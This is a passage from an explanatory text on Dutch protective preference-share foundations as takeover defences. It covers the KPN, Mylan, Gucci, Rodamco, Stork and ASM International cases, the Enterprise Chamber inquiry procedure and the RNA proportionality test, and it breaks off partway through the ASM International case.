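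On 9 August 2013, Carlos Slim's Mexican telecoms group América Móvil announced a cash bid of €2.40 a share, or about €7.2 billion in total, for the roughly 70% of KPN that it did not own. KPN wanted at least €3 a share, according to domain-b's *America Movil withdraws €7.2-bn bid for Dutch telco Royal KPN* (2013). KPN had just agreed to sell its German subsidiary E-Plus to Telefónica Deutschland. Four days after the bid, Foundation Preference Shares B KPN published a statement of concern about América Móvil's intentions, including its position on that sale (*Press releases*, 2013).

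The foundation exercised its option on 29 August. KPN reported that it issued 4,258,098,272 preference shares, with one vote each, and that the foundation paid a quarter of their nominal value. AFM's *Koninklijke KPN N.V* (2013), an entry in the regulator's register, gives a nominal value of €0.24 and a new total of 8,528,352,936 votes. The foundation therefore paid about €255.5 million for 49.93% of the votes, and América Móvil's share fell from 29.8% to 14.9%. The sum was far more than the few million euros such foundations typically pay, because KPN had billions of shares with a fairly high nominal value.

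Stichting Preferente Aandelen B KPN (2013) called América Móvil's approach hostile because the bidder had not first tried to agree on a merger protocol, a contract between bidder and company on the terms of a bid, and had filed its offer document with the AFM without consulting KPN. The foundation wanted negotiated, enforceable commitments of fixed duration on matters such as jobs, strategy and infrastructure. It said that its five directors were independent of KPN, that it favoured the E-Plus sale, and that its holding was temporary.

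América Móvil replied the next day that the foundation's stance would hurt KPN's customers, employees and shareholders, and that it was prepared to withdraw (finanzen.at (2013)). The two companies still kept talking for several weeks. On 16 October the AFM approved the offer document, and América Móvil announced the same day that it would not launch the bid. It said it could no longer acquire more than half the votes, which it considered essential (RTTNews, *America Movil Says It Will Not Launch Intended KPN Offer* (2013)).

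KPN's chairman and chief executive instead blamed a failure to agree on price and other terms, according to Capacity Media's *América Móvil withdraws KPN offer* (2013). Telecompaper's *America Movil abandons KPN takeover bid* (2013) adds that a deal had seemed close, but KPN would not continue without a higher price. Both explanations are probably true. Without the foundation's votes, América Móvil could have taken its €2.40 offer directly to the shareholders when KPN refused it. The votes allowed KPN to hold out for a higher price, so América Móvil had to pay more or leave.

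### Did KPN's foundation act too early?

Chazen and Werdmuller report that some observers saw the exercise of the option as a "pre-emptive strike", meant to help KPN's board win a higher price and better assurances on governance. América Móvil was still talking to KPN, the unions and the government at the time. Dutch takeover law does not require a merger protocol, so the foundation was punishing the bidder for skipping a step that was only customary. América Móvil also disputed the facts, saying it had discussed the deal with KPN's management and board and with the government, and that all of them had favoured it.

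The foundation's timing also supports the critics. On 26 September, four weeks after taking half the votes, it appointed Rabobank and Rothschild to advise it on the financial side of the bid. América Móvil had no approved offer document until three weeks later, so shareholders could not have accepted the offer before then.

In the foundation's defence, it had first tried a milder step, a public warning on 13 August, which did not produce the negotiation it wanted. It also faced a deadline, although it did not give this as a reason. According to KPN's *EGM invitation to vote on E-Plus sale* (2013), shareholders would vote on the sale on 2 October, and only those who held shares on 4 September could take part. By exercising the option on 29 August, the foundation secured a vote at a meeting where a holder of nearly 30% would otherwise have had great influence. It also partly achieved its stated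 aim of getting América Móvil to negotiate, since weeks of talks followed.

The foundation may also have acted out of concern for national security. Telecompaper's *KPN foundation to give up controlling stake* (2013) summarises a reconstruction by NRC Handelsblad, whose sources said that the directors worried about assets such as the 112 emergency number falling into foreign hands. The newspaper also reported pressure from the government, which had not yet formed an opinion on the national importance of KPN's network. If this is right, five private individuals were deciding a matter of national security because the state had given up its special share and had not settled its own position.

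On balance, the critics have the better case on timing. The foundation could have announced in mid-August that it would take the shares before the E-Plus record date unless América Móvil agreed to negotiate. That would have created most of the same pressure and given the bidder a chance to comply. No court ruled on this, because América Móvil chose not to sue.

### Mylan, 2015

Mylan, a drug maker that had just moved to the Netherlands, granted its foundation the option on 3 April 2015. Observers widely expected Israel's Teva to make a hostile bid. The foundation exercised the option on 23 July, before Teva had formally confirmed that it would bid, and could then cast about half the votes in a company worth more than $20 billion. Mylan's shares traded on Nasdaq, so the Dutch rule that a shareholder with 30% of the votes must bid for the whole company did not stop the foundation from acting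 this early.

Chazen and Werdmuller think the foundation acted then because of a different vote, in which Mylan's shareholders would decide whether to issue shares to buy the drug company Perrigo. Many saw the purchase as a way to drive off Teva, which owned about 4.6% of Mylan's ordinary shares and might have voted against the share issue. Observers expected the foundation to vote only enough of its shares to offset Teva's, much as Lindeboom's foundation could by taking 29 million shares.

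On 27 July, four days after the exercise, Teva announced that it would buy Allergan's generic-drugs business and drop its plan to bid for Mylan. A purchase of that size takes more than four days to negotiate, so Teva must have been working on it before the foundation exercised the option. Even unexercised, the option may have made Allergan look like the easier purchase, but so may Mylan's plan to buy Perrigo or its general resistance. Mylan's shareholders later approved the Perrigo bid, but it failed because most Perrigo shareholders declined to sell.

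KPN's foundation used its votes to keep a bidder from taking control. Mylan's foundation acquired its votes largely to support management's proposed acquisition of Perrigo. This is harder to justify as protection, because the foundation would be using a holding meant to be temporary to help change the company permanently. Ordinary shareholders who thought Perrigo too expensive had as much reason to object as Teva, which was bidding for Mylan.

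Mylan appears to be the most recent exercise, and Chazen and Werdmuller count it as the fourth in 15 years.

### Withdrawing the shares

In its *Policy of the Foundation*, Foundation Preference Shares B KPN states that, barring exceptional circumstances, it should use its votes for only a limited period. In its view, KPN's management should not ignore a changed balance of power among the shareholders for long. The policy is sensible, but the foundation cannot simply hand back its shares. KPN has to cancel them, which takes several months.

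On 10 November 2013, 25 days after América Móvil withdrew its bid, the foundation asked KPN to call a general meeting to vote on cancelling the preference shares. The meeting approved the cancellation on 10 January 2014 (KPN, 2014). Creditors then had two months to object, because cancelling the shares meant returning capital that KPN might otherwise have used to pay its debts. The cancellation took effect on 21 March, and the foundation got back the amount it had paid plus a sum similar to a dividend for the time it had held the shares (KPN, 2014).

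The foundation therefore held half the votes for 204 days, 156 of them after the bidder had withdrawn. Under the terms it publishes today, the dividend is 12-month Euribor, a rate at which banks lend to each other, plus 1% on the amount paid for the shares. At a total rate of 1.5%, the dividend for the 204 days would have been about €2.1 million.

KPN's shareholders also agreed to lower the nominal value of the shares to make the defence cheaper. At the present nominal value of €0.04, the foundation could take the same number of shares for about €43 million. On the day of the cancellation, the AFM registered that the foundation again had a call option, this time on 4,270,254,663 shares, one fewer than all the ordinary shares (AFM's *Stichting Preferente Aandelen B KPN* (2014)). KPN's boards had acknowledged that the foundation's right to take shares was "unconditional and continuous", according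 to Connectivity Business. A bidder that waits until the shares are cancelled therefore faces the same defence when it bids again.

Article 2:99 of the Civil Code requires a simple majority for a resolution to cancel shares, or two thirds of the votes cast if less than half the issued capital is represented. A foundation with half the capital can usually meet either threshold almost alone. It can also block a cancellation that the other shareholders want, so cancellation depends more on the foundation's willingness to leave than on the voting rule.

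A foundation that stayed below 30% may instead be unable to get its shares cancelled when it wants to. If Lindeboom's foundation took 42.86 million shares and holders of 70 million ordinary shares attend, it needs another 13.6 million votes to pass the cancellation, about a fifth of the ordinary votes at the meeting. Most investors would gladly support it. But a large shareholder who likes the foundation's support for management could vote against it, and if the cancellation failed, the foundation would have to keep paying interest on its loan. There is also no deadline, because the two-year limit applies to the exemption from the duty to bid, which the foundation never needed. To avoid this problem, the foundation can make the company promise in the option agreement to propose cancellation on request, and ask the main shareholders for their support before it takes the shares.

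An NV can repurchase its own shares only if they are fully paid up; otherwise article 2:98 makes the acquisition void. Repurchase otherwise looks simpler than cancellation, because the board can buy shares back under an authorisation from the general meeting, and the company cannot vote shares it owns. But a foundation that has paid only a quarter would first have to pay the rest. At KPN this would have meant finding another €766 million, so cancellation was the only practical method.

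### The response period and investment screening

Parliament has since given companies and the government some protection that they lacked in 2013. Under article 2:114b of the Civil Code, in force since May 2021, the management board of a listed NV can invoke a 250-day response period if the supervisory board approves. It can do so when shareholders ask for a vote on appointing or removing directors, or when somebody announces a bid that the company has not agreed to. The management board must judge that the request or bid substantially conflicts with the company's interest.

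During the statutory cooling-off period, the general meeting cannot appoint, suspend or dismiss directors unless the board proposes it. The board must use the time to collect information and consult the works council and shareholders with at least 3% of the capital. Those shareholders can ask the Enterprise Chamber to end the period early. One ground is that the company has activated another defence with a similar purpose and has not ended it within a reasonable time after they asked it to.

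When the competitor demands a new supervisory board, Lindeboom can delay the vote for 250 days, longer than KPN's foundation held its shares. Lindeboom's foundation can use that time to hear the parties and see whether they reach an agreement before deciding whether to exercise its option. If it takes half the votes in the first week, it has to explain why the delay was not enough, and it may give shareholders a reason to have the delay ended.

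The 250-day response period is a good substitute for the option if the aim is to gain time, but a patient bidder can wait until it ends and then vote out the board. The period does not stop anyone from buying shares in the meantime. Only the company's own management can invoke it, so a foundation cannot use it to protect the mission from management. It is not available to unlisted companies.

Investment screening addresses a concern that KPN's directors reportedly had. Since October 2020, a Dutch statute has let the government prohibit anyone from acquiring controlling influence over a telecoms provider if this would threaten the public interest. Since June 2023, a broader statute, the Wet Vifo, has required notification of investments in certain vital companies, operators of business campuses and companies with sensitive technology. The government can attach conditions to such an investment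 or prohibit it on grounds of national security.

If América Móvil made its bid today, ministers could investigate control of the emergency number, and the foundation would have little reason to do it for them. Dutch companies can therefore no longer rely as easily on national security to justify a private defence. They can still use the other justifications, because the government will not block a buyer for cutting jobs or abandoning a company's mission if national security is not at risk.

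### Effects on share prices and bids

Dutch investors have complained for decades that defences cost them money. Frentrop's *Beschermingsconstructies* collected the arguments in 1988, when the stock exchange was pressing companies to reduce their defences. Critics said defences made managers complacent, lowered share prices relative to earnings and so made capital more expensive, and kept away bidders who would have paid a premium. Supporters said defences gave the company time and a stronger negotiating position, and let managers invest for the long term.

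Frentrop did not test these claims, but noted who made them. The exchange's members earned money from trading, and the directors who praised defences had jobs to protect. The stronger negotiating position benefits shareholders only if the board is willing to sell. When the publisher Elsevier announced a bid for its rival Kluwer in June 1987, Kluwer's chairman said the next day that he opposed a takeover at any price.

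Researchers can try to measure how defences affect a company's value by comparing companies with and without them, but it is difficult to find enough companies without them. Kolfschoten, de Haan and Couwenberg (2000), in *Nieuwe fondsen minder beschermd*, reproduce a count from January 1998 in which only 13 of 159 Amsterdam-listed companies had no defence. They found that only two of the 34 companies that listed in 1998 and 1999 had none. These new companies had fewer defences each, although 21 of them could issue protective preference shares. The counts do not measure the defences' effect on value.

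The companies also differ in ways that affect both their defences and their value. In the 1998 count, 42 of the 159 companies had a shareholder with more than 40% of the shares. Such a company is hard to take over without that shareholder's consent, whether or not it has a foundation. If its shares trade at a different price from those of a company with many small shareholders, preference shares may not be the reason.

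An event study avoids some of these problems by examining a single company over a few days. The researcher estimates how the share would have moved with the market and treats the rest of the movement as the effect of the news. But companies typically grant the option before they list, when their shares have no market price. The share price does react when the option is exercised, but the reaction is hard to interpret. The news from KPN on 29 August 2013 made a takeover less likely and a higher bid more likely, so a small movement in the share price could mean that investors saw little effect or that the two effects cancelled out.

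Deterrence is harder still to measure, because a bidder who reads Lindeboom's articles and gives up leaves no record. The option may have been exercised four times in 15 years because it deterred almost everyone, or because few people wanted to make hostile bids. To find out, a researcher would need to know about approaches that companies rejected privately and plans that bidders abandoned before contacting the company, and neither side has much reason to publish them.

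Even a large deterrent effect might barely show in the share price. If Lindeboom trades at €40 a share and has a 5% chance each year of a bid at a premium of €16, the prospect of that premium is worth €0.80 a share for the year. If the foundation halves the chance of a bid but raises the premium to €20, that value falls to €0.50. The shareholders' loss of €0.30 is 0.75% of the share price, less than the share might move on an ordinary day.

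## What the Enterprise Chamber can order and the test it applies

An investor who wants to challenge a Dutch defence in court usually goes to the Enterprise Chamber, because it can act within days and can change who controls a company while the case is still running.

### The inquiry procedure

Inquiry cases start at the Enterprise Chamber, although it is part of an appeal court. Three professional judges sit with two lay experts, who, according to Chazen and Werdmuller, are often former accountants or tax advisers.

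The procedure has two stages. In the first, the court decides whether there are well-founded reasons to doubt that the company has been run properly. If there are, it can appoint investigators to examine the company's affairs and write a report. In the second, a party asks the court to find mismanagement based on that report. Mismanagement requires a breach of elementary principles of responsible business, so a decision that merely turned out badly is not enough. If the court finds mismanagement, it can suspend or annul resolutions, dismiss directors, appoint temporary ones, temporarily depart from the articles of association, put shares under temporary management or even dissolve the company.

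According to a Tweede Kamer paper, the aims of an inquiry include finding out who was responsible for any mismanagement, and perhaps deterring it. The paper also cites a June 2009 Supreme Court ruling that the Enterprise Chamber should refuse a request that is purely about money and would serve none of these aims. The Enterprise Chamber cannot award damages, but Chazen and Werdmuller note that investors often use its findings to claim them elsewhere.

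An investigation takes months, so the court's power to order immediate measures often matters more. It can use this power as soon as someone requests an investigation, and the measures can last until the proceedings end. If no investigation has begun, the court must first provisionally find well-founded reasons to doubt how the company is run, and it must weigh the interests of everyone involved. It can then order almost any temporary measure, such as stopping a foundation from voting its preference shares, postponing a shareholders' meeting or appointing a director with a deciding vote. Parties often start the procedure just to get such an order. A temporary order can have a permanent result, since few bidders will keep their financing in place for a year while investigators work.

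The case of Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, shows how far this power now reaches. In October 2025, at the request of Nexperia's management, the Enterprise Chamber suspended the company's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, appointed an independent director with a deciding vote, and put all but one of its shares under an outsider's management. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation and kept these measures in force. No protective foundation was involved, but the court took the votes away from an owner of the whole company before anyone had found mismanagement, so a foundation that holds half the votes has no reason to expect more lenient treatment.

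The only appeal is to the Supreme Court, which considers whether the Enterprise Chamber applied the law correctly and gave sufficient reasons, but does not re-examine the facts.

### Summary proceedings and full civil suits

An opponent of the defence can also go to an ordinary district court, either in summary proceedings, where a judge gives a quick provisional decision, or in a full civil suit. In each of the three procedures, the court has different powers over preference shares that a foundation already holds.

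| Procedure | Possible orders on issued preference shares | Main drawback for the opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inquiry procedure | Suspend the votes or put the shares under temporary management; after a finding of mismanagement, annul the company's resolution | Only certain parties may start it |
| Summary proceedings | Forbid the foundation to vote, or order it to co-operate in cancelling the shares | The order is provisional, and the judge cannot annul a resolution |
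| Full civil suit | Declare a resolution void or annul it, interpret the option agreement, award damages | The vote will usually be over before judgment |

Annulling a resolution is of limited use against a foundation that exercises an option. The relevant resolution is the one that granted the option, perhaps ten years earlier, and the one-year period for challenging an ordinary defect in it has passed. The opponent would do better to argue that the foundation has misused a valid option. If the court agrees, it can forbid the foundation to vote without annulling the resolution.

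### Who may start an inquiry

Article 2:346 of the Civil Code lists who may ask for an inquiry. In an unlisted company with an issued capital of up to €22.5 million, shareholders need a tenth of that capital or shares with a total nominal value of €225,000. Above €22.5 million, 1% is enough. Holders of listed shares also qualify if their shares are worth €20 million on the exchange. The articles of association can lower these thresholds. A reform that took effect in 2013 introduced the higher thresholds for large companies. The stated aims of the bill, published in Staatscourant's *Wijziging van boek 2 van het Burgerlijk Wetboek* (2011), were to adjust access to the procedure and strengthen its safeguards.

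The company can also ask for an inquiry, as Nexperia did, and so can a trade union with members at the company. The Tweede Kamer explains that a union whose members work only for a subsidiary can ask for an inquiry at the parent, provided the parent has dominant control and does more to set the subsidiary's policy than vote its shares. The public prosecutor at the Amsterdam court can ask for an inquiry in the public interest.

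Lindeboom's competitor, with 29 million shares, meets every one of these thresholds, but the foundation meets none, because its single priority share has a nominal value of ten cents. The foundation could veto a change to the purpose clause but could not ask the Enterprise Chamber to investigate a board that was quietly running down the drinking-water business.

The same article lets anyone request an inquiry, whatever their shareholding, if the articles of association or an agreement with the company grant them that right. PostNL's foundation has such a right in its option agreement. A founder whose foundation can veto amendments to the articles is better off putting the right there, because shareholders then cannot remove it without the foundation's consent. At Lindeboom, one sentence would be enough: "The holder of the priority share may request an inquiry into the policy and affairs of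 the company."

The right to request an inquiry has to be stated expressly, because the court will not readily infer it from a close relationship with the company. *No shares, no right of inquiry*, the law firm TK's account of a ruling of 20 November 2025, describes how a company called Wood tried to start an inquiry at two companies with which it had a co-operation agreement. The agreement promised Wood 20% of the depositary receipts for one euro, but conditions for the transfer had not been met. Wood relied on a 2014 Supreme Court ruling that treats a provider of risk capital like a shareholder if its economic interest is comparable. The Enterprise Chamber refused the request and said Wood could enforce its agreement in the ordinary courts. A priority foundation would have an even weaker argument than Wood, because it has almost no economic interest.

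A foundation with little money can start an inquiry relatively cheaply because the company normally pays the investigators, though the foundation still needs its own lawyers. Before requesting an inquiry, it must put its objections to the company's boards in writing and give them reasonable time to respond. If the court finds that the foundation had no reasonable ground for its request, the company can claim damages.

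The inquiry procedure works less well against a protective foundation. An inquiry must concern a company, or another legal person that runs a business large enough to need a works council. A protective foundation has no employees, so nobody can ask for an inquiry into it. Opponents have to ask for an inquiry into the company and argue that the foundation's conduct is part of the company's affairs, a point that later became important in the ASM International case.

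### Gucci: shares for an employee foundation

In early 1999 the French luxury group LVMH built up a stake of about 34% in Gucci, an Italian fashion house whose parent was a Dutch NV. Gucci responded by issuing new shares to a foundation for its employees. It had lent the foundation the money to pay for them, so the issue added votes but no new capital. Gucci then issued a much larger block to a friendly French group, Pinault-Printemps-Redoute (PPR). The Rose Sheet's *LVMH v. Gucci*, a trade report, puts PPR's stake at 42%. A new block of that size would by itself have reduced LVMH's 34% to about 20%.

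LVMH went to the Enterprise Chamber, which ruled on 27 May 1999. According to ESB, a Dutch economics journal, the court accepted the deal with PPR but not the employee foundation, and thought that Gucci should have talked to LVMH. This last point anticipated the later case law, which justifies a defence mainly as a way to make room for negotiation.

The Supreme Court set the ruling aside on 27 September 2000 because the Enterprise Chamber had skipped the investigation. It held that the Enterprise Chamber could find mismanagement, and take the measures that follow from such a finding, only on the basis of an investigators' report. LVMH then asked for a full investigation, and the Enterprise Chamber ordered one on 8 March 2001. The Rose Sheet reported that the investigation would probably take six months, that LVMH wanted PPR either to bid for all of Gucci or to cancel the deal, and that Gucci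 and PPR would appeal. The parties settled in September 2001, so no court gave a final judgment on the shares.

The correction is sensible, because annulling a share issue or dismissing a board is a serious step to take without establishing the facts. But it made the full procedure too slow for most takeover fights. Almost two years after its first ruling in LVMH's case, the Enterprise Chamber had got no further than ordering the investigation. Since then, an opponent who needs a result before the next shareholders' meeting has had to ask for an immediate measure.

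### Rodamco North America: ordinary shares against Westfield

Rodamco North America (RNA), a Dutch company, owned 41 American shopping centres. In August 2001 the Australian shopping-centre group Westfield bought 23.9% of RNA from the Dutch pension fund ABP for €537 million, according to Westfield Holdings. The other shares were widely held, so this stake was enough to dominate a poorly attended shareholders' meeting.

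Westfield and ABP proposed that an external manager should run the company in place of its two boards, with Westfield represented in the new arrangement. Both boards refused unanimously, saying that the plan did not serve the interests of all shareholders (quoted in GlobeSt, *Westfield Pays 920 Mil for 24 of Rodamco*, 2001). Rodamco then invited Westfield to bid for the whole company, but Westfield declined and called for a shareholders' meeting to dismiss the board (Vletter-van Dort and Keijzer, *Bescherming van beursvennootschappen*, 2016).

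Rodamco had no defence in place, so it quickly set up a foundation, Stichting RNA. On 23 September 2001 it issued 14.7 million ordinary shares to the foundation and gave it an option to raise its stake to 41.2%. Rodamco North America's *RNA repurchases shares from Voting Trust* (2002) gives the number of other shares as 45.1 million, so the foundation had about 24.6% of the enlarged total and Westfield's stake fell to about 18%. The company later bought the foundation's shares back for €130.3 million, or €8.86 each, while Westfield had paid roughly €50 a share. Although these were ordinary shares, the agreement treated them much like protective preference shares, giving the foundation cheap votes but no part of the proceeds if somebody bought the company.

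In January 2002 Rodamco agreed to sell its assets to a group made up of Westfield itself and two American property companies, Simon and Rouse. On 22 February the Enterprise Chamber ruled that the shareholders could not vote yet (Rodamco North America, 2002), so the company had to postpone their meeting. The foundation began to wind itself up, sold its shares back to the company and did not vote at the new meeting on 25 March.

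The Enterprise Chamber ruled three days before that meeting. According to Rodamco North America's summary, the court let the meeting go ahead and found that the boards had sufficiently explored alternatives. But it also found mismanagement in the use of the foundation and in two other matters, including the terms for paying executives after a change of control. Rodamco amended the executives' contracts and appealed (*RNA implements ruling Enterprise Chamber and will file for appeal*, 2002). The shareholders approved the sale by a large majority and agreed to liquidate the company.

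On 18 April 2003 the Supreme Court disagreed about the foundation. It held that a company may take a temporary defensive measure if this is necessary for the continuity of the company's policy and for the people involved in it. This depended on whether Rodamco's board could reasonably have thought it needed the measure to preserve the existing position until talks had produced a result. To stay in place, the measure must also remain an adequate and proportionate response to the danger of an unwanted takeover, and in principle it cannot be permanent.

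This ruling came 13 months after the shareholders voted to sell Rodamco's assets. Vletter-van Dort and Keijzer point out that the defence did not keep Rodamco independent, since a substantial part of its assets went to Westfield. Its shareholders may still have benefited. Westfield had first sought influence over the whole company without bidding for the other 76% of the shares, but a few months later it took part in an offer to all shareholders worth €54.11 a share. Rodamco North America's *RNA shareholders overwhelmingly support sale of the Company* puts this 26.3% above the share price before Westfield bought its stake. The company had reason to choose a flattering comparison, and nobody can know what shareholders would have received under Westfield's original plan. But the defence seems to have achieved the purpose that the Supreme Court later accepted, which was to give the parties time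 to negotiate.

Overkleeft, in *De positie van aandeelhouders in beursvennootschappen*, counts the Gucci and Rodamco rulings among the developments that strengthened shareholders between 1999 and 2004. The company won in Rodamco, but the ruling also gave shareholders a standard for challenging a defence, in particular one that has lasted too long.

### The RNA test

Lawyers call this standard the RNA test. A foundation's board can use it as four questions:

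1. Could the board reasonably believe that there was a threat to the company's continuity or policy, or to the interests of its stakeholders?
2. Was the measure an adequate and proportionate response to that threat?
3. Was the measure temporary?
4. Did the board weigh the alternatives?

The board has considerable discretion on the first question. A court should accept the board's view if it was reasonable, even if the court would have assessed the bidder more favourably. The fourth question helps a court judge whether the measure was proportionate.

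The board must be able to answer the second question at any time while it holds the shares. A measure that is proportionate while a bidder refuses to talk may become disproportionate once the bidder has gone. According to Vletter-van Dort and Keijzer, two years has been regarded as an acceptable period since the ruling. That is also the longest period for which a protective foundation is exempt from the duty to bid, but a foundation is not entitled to keep its shares that long if the threat ends sooner.

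Dutch courts require a takeover defence to be reasonable and proportionate. Chazen and Werdmuller compare this requirement with the Unocal doctrine, which Delaware courts apply to takeover defences.

The requirement that a defence be temporary does not apply to rights in the company's articles, which Vletter-van Dort and Keijzer say can last until somebody amends the articles. It does limit a mission foundation that relies on preference shares. If a new owner wanted to change the company's main business, that could count as a threat to the company's policy, and the foundation might lawfully take preference shares to force talks about the change. But it could not keep half the votes for as long as the owner still wanted the change.

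### An exercise that passes and one that fails

Suppose Lindeboom's competitor, which owns 29 million shares, announces a bid for the whole company. The competitor says it will close the laboratory that designs Lindeboom's filters, and it demands a new supervisory board. Lindeboom's management board invokes the 250-day response period, but for seven months the competitor refuses to discuss the laboratory. The protective foundation meets the competitor, the works council and several large investors. It asks the competitor for written commitments and gives it three weeks to start talks. When the competitor lets the deadline pass, the foundation takes 29 million preference shares, just enough to cancel the competitor's votes. Five months later the competitor agrees in writing to keep the laboratory open for five years, and the same week the foundation asks Lindeboom to propose cancelling the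 preference shares.

This exercise should pass. Losing the laboratory could harm the company's future as well as its staff, so the foundation could reasonably see a threat. It tried two milder steps and waited while the company tried a third. It took no more votes than the competitor had, and it asked for its shares to be cancelled when the reason for holding them ended. If it had taken 100 million shares, it would have had to explain why matching the competitor's votes was not enough. It might have succeeded, for instance by showing that funds friendly to the competitor held another 20 million shares.

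Now suppose nobody has bid for Lindeboom. A pension fund with 12 million shares thinks the company pays its executives too much, and it asks shareholders to appoint one new member to a supervisory board of six. Lindeboom's chief executive calls the foundation's chair. Two days later the foundation takes 42 million preference shares, a number just small enough to avoid the duty to bid, and votes against the candidate. The foundation has not spoken to the fund. Eighteen months later it still holds the shares, because the fund "might try again".

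This exercise should fail on every question. One critical director out of six cannot take over the company or change its policy alone, and executive pay is an ordinary subject for shareholders to argue about. The obvious alternative was to persuade shareholders to vote for somebody else. The foundation's stated reason for keeping the shares will never expire. Giving them up straight after the vote would not have helped much, because no threat justified taking them in the first place.

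With 12% of the ordinary shares, the fund could have asked before the meeting for an inquiry and an order suspending the foundation's votes. Even after the foundation received 42 million new shares, the fund would hold about 8.5% of the capital, worth €480 million, far more than the €20 million that article 2:346 requires. If the fund waits until after the meeting, the court can still stop the foundation from voting again, but the fund will probably need a new meeting to get its candidate appointed.

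## How the courts ruled on Stork, ASM International and AkzoNobel

Four foundations exercised an option between 2006 and 2015, but investors went to court over only two of them, at the industrial group Stork and the chip-equipment maker ASM International. Both companies were fighting activist shareholders. América Móvil and Teva, the bidders for KPN and Mylan, never sued. As Chazen and Werdmuller wrote in 2015, no court had therefore tested whether a foundation may block a bid that most ordinary shareholders support. The AkzoNobel case of 2017 arose from a proposed takeover, but the foundation there held priority shares and did not use them.

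### Stork

Stork worked in aerospace, food systems and technical services, and employed about 12,400 people. Two hedge funds, Centaurus and Paulson, bought shares in it in 2004 and then pressed it to concentrate on aerospace and sell its other businesses. According to Eurofound's *Court ruling on dispute over shareholder powers in aviation company* (2007), both of Stork's boards, the works council and the unions opposed the break-up.

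In October 2006 a large majority at a shareholders' meeting backed the funds. Management refused to treat the vote as binding because only about 52% of the shares were represented (DutchNews, *Stork split-up vote not binding, says board*, 2006). The funds held 33% of Stork, or about 63% of the votes at a meeting of that size, so they could have carried the motion alone. The result is therefore weak evidence of what other shareholders wanted. But low attendance does not normally invalidate a Dutch resolution. Management's better argument, which the Enterprise Chamber later accepted, was that the meeting had no power to decide strategy.

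Before it used its foundation, Stork asked a court to suspend the funds' votes for three years. It sued both funds on 16 October 2006 under a statute on the disclosure of large shareholdings (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2006). The funds still called another meeting, for 18 January 2007, to dismiss the entire supervisory board. Stork fell under the structure regime, so shareholders could remove its managers only by replacing that board. Shareholders had gained the legal right to dismiss the board only in October 2004.

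The Stork Foundation exercised its option in December and received half the votes, which cut the funds' share from about 30% to about 15%. DutchNews' *Stork ups takeover defences with prefs* (2006) quotes the company as calling the funds "a serious threat to the development, independence and continuity of Stork". The funds argued that companies issue such shares only to prevent takeovers, according to DutchNews' *Stork may face hedge fund legal action* (2006). They asked the Enterprise Chamber to reverse the share issue, or at least to stop the foundation from voting, and to dismiss the supervisory board.

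The court ruled on 17 January, the day before the meeting. It decided that the foundation could not keep its shares, but that the shareholders could not vote on dismissing the supervisory board. It ordered an investigation of Stork's management since September 2005 and added three supervisory directors of its own choice.

The foundation lost because its option agreement covered hostile bidders but not activists. The court therefore did not need to decide whether two funds with 30% of the votes were enough of a threat to justify the foundation taking half the votes. Chazen and Werdmuller point out that companies now word the option more broadly, so this part of the ruling helps few opponents today.

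News reports disagree on what happened to the shares. DutchNews' *Stork ruling pleases both sides* (2007) says the court annulled them, while Business Recorder's *Dutch court suspends Stork poison pill* says it ordered the foundation to revoke them. The second version is more likely. After the Supreme Court's Gucci ruling, the Enterprise Chamber could annul a share issue only on the basis of an investigators' report, and it had just ordered the investigation.

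The ban on the dismissal vote has mattered more to later cases. Huub Willems, who presided over the court, said the funds could not force the company to change its strategy drastically. According to Chazen and Werdmuller, the court reasoned that the boards set strategy, so shareholders could not use a dismissal to impose their own, especially while still in talks with the boards. VEB (2024) calls this division of roles the Stork doctrine. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in July 2007, when it rejected investors' argument that the bank ABN AMRO needed their approval to sell its American subsidiary LaSalle.

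Shareholders cannot set the strategy themselves, and dismissing the board is the one strong remedy the law gives them if they think the strategy is wrong. That right is of little use if they cannot dismiss directors over strategy. A narrower reading of the ruling is that the court objected mainly to the timing. Chazen and Werdmuller think it might have ruled differently if the funds had first exhausted every chance of a compromise.

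The three new directors were Wim Kok, a former prime minister, Cees van Lede, who had led AkzoNobel until 2003, and Dudley Eustace, a former finance director of Philips and Ahold. DutchNews' *Kok, Van Lede and Eustace to Stork board* (2007) reported that they would have the controlling vote in strategic disputes between Stork and the funds. Neither side had chosen the three directors, who would now decide the question that the foundation had tried to settle with its votes. Both sides said they were satisfied for the time being, according to IPE, and they later settled under the three directors' supervision.

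Stork soon lost its independence. According to Advocatie, the British private equity firm Candover took it over in a deal of November 2007. Stork left the stock exchange, the two funds sold their 31.4% stake for €48.40 a share, and the food division was also up for sale. The foundation, whose only purpose was to protect Stork's independence or existence, had held its votes for about a month.

### ASM International

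Arthur del Prado, the founder and former chief executive of ASM International, owned 21% of the company, and his son Chuck ran it. Hermes, a British pension fund, owned 15%, and Fursa, an American hedge fund, owned 6%. These figures come from Hoge Raad (2010), a law report on the Supreme Court's eventual ruling. Hermes and Fursa wanted the company to split off ASM Pacific Technology, a profitable subsidiary. VEB (2009) complained that the subsidiary's earnings never reached the shareholders. When the founder resisted the split, the two funds proposed to replace his son and the supervisory board at the meeting on 21 May 2008.

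The foundation exercised its option a week before the meeting. ASM International (2008) announced the exercise on 14 May, although VEB's account could suggest that it happened at the meeting. The foundation called for 21,985 preference shares, each with 1,000 votes because its nominal value was €40 and that of an ordinary share €0.04. A quarter of their total nominal value came to less than €220,000.

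Sources also differ slightly on the foundation's share of the votes. The company gave it as "up to 29.9%" and the law report as just over 29%. The regulator's register, in AFM's *ASM International N.V*, shows a total of 76,260,131 votes at the end of 2008, which puts the foundation's share at 28.8%. The foundation stayed below 30% on all three figures, presumably to avoid having to bid for all the shares.

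This was enough to change the likely result. If every shareholder voted, the founder supported his son, and a simple majority could dismiss the directors, Hermes and Fursa would have needed half of the votes that belonged to neither side before the exercise and about 85% afterwards. DutchNews' *ASMI erects takeover defences* (2008) reported that the foundation and the founder together now had a majority. On the year-end figures they had about 44% of the votes, a majority only if enough other shareholders did not vote.

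The foundation's chairman, Michiel van Galen, said the board had acted independently and del Prado had put no pressure on it, although it had consulted both of the company's boards. Chuck del Prado said the exercise might give management "a breathing space". This is close to what the RNA test allows, provided the company uses the time to talk. The same day, the company promised to bring its rules on appointing and dismissing directors into line with the Dutch Corporate Governance Code in 2010. It also promised to propose a restructuring that year if the market still valued its weaker division, which made equipment for processing silicon wafers, at less than a year's sales. Hermes and Fursa, who wanted new directors the following week, would have had to wait two years.

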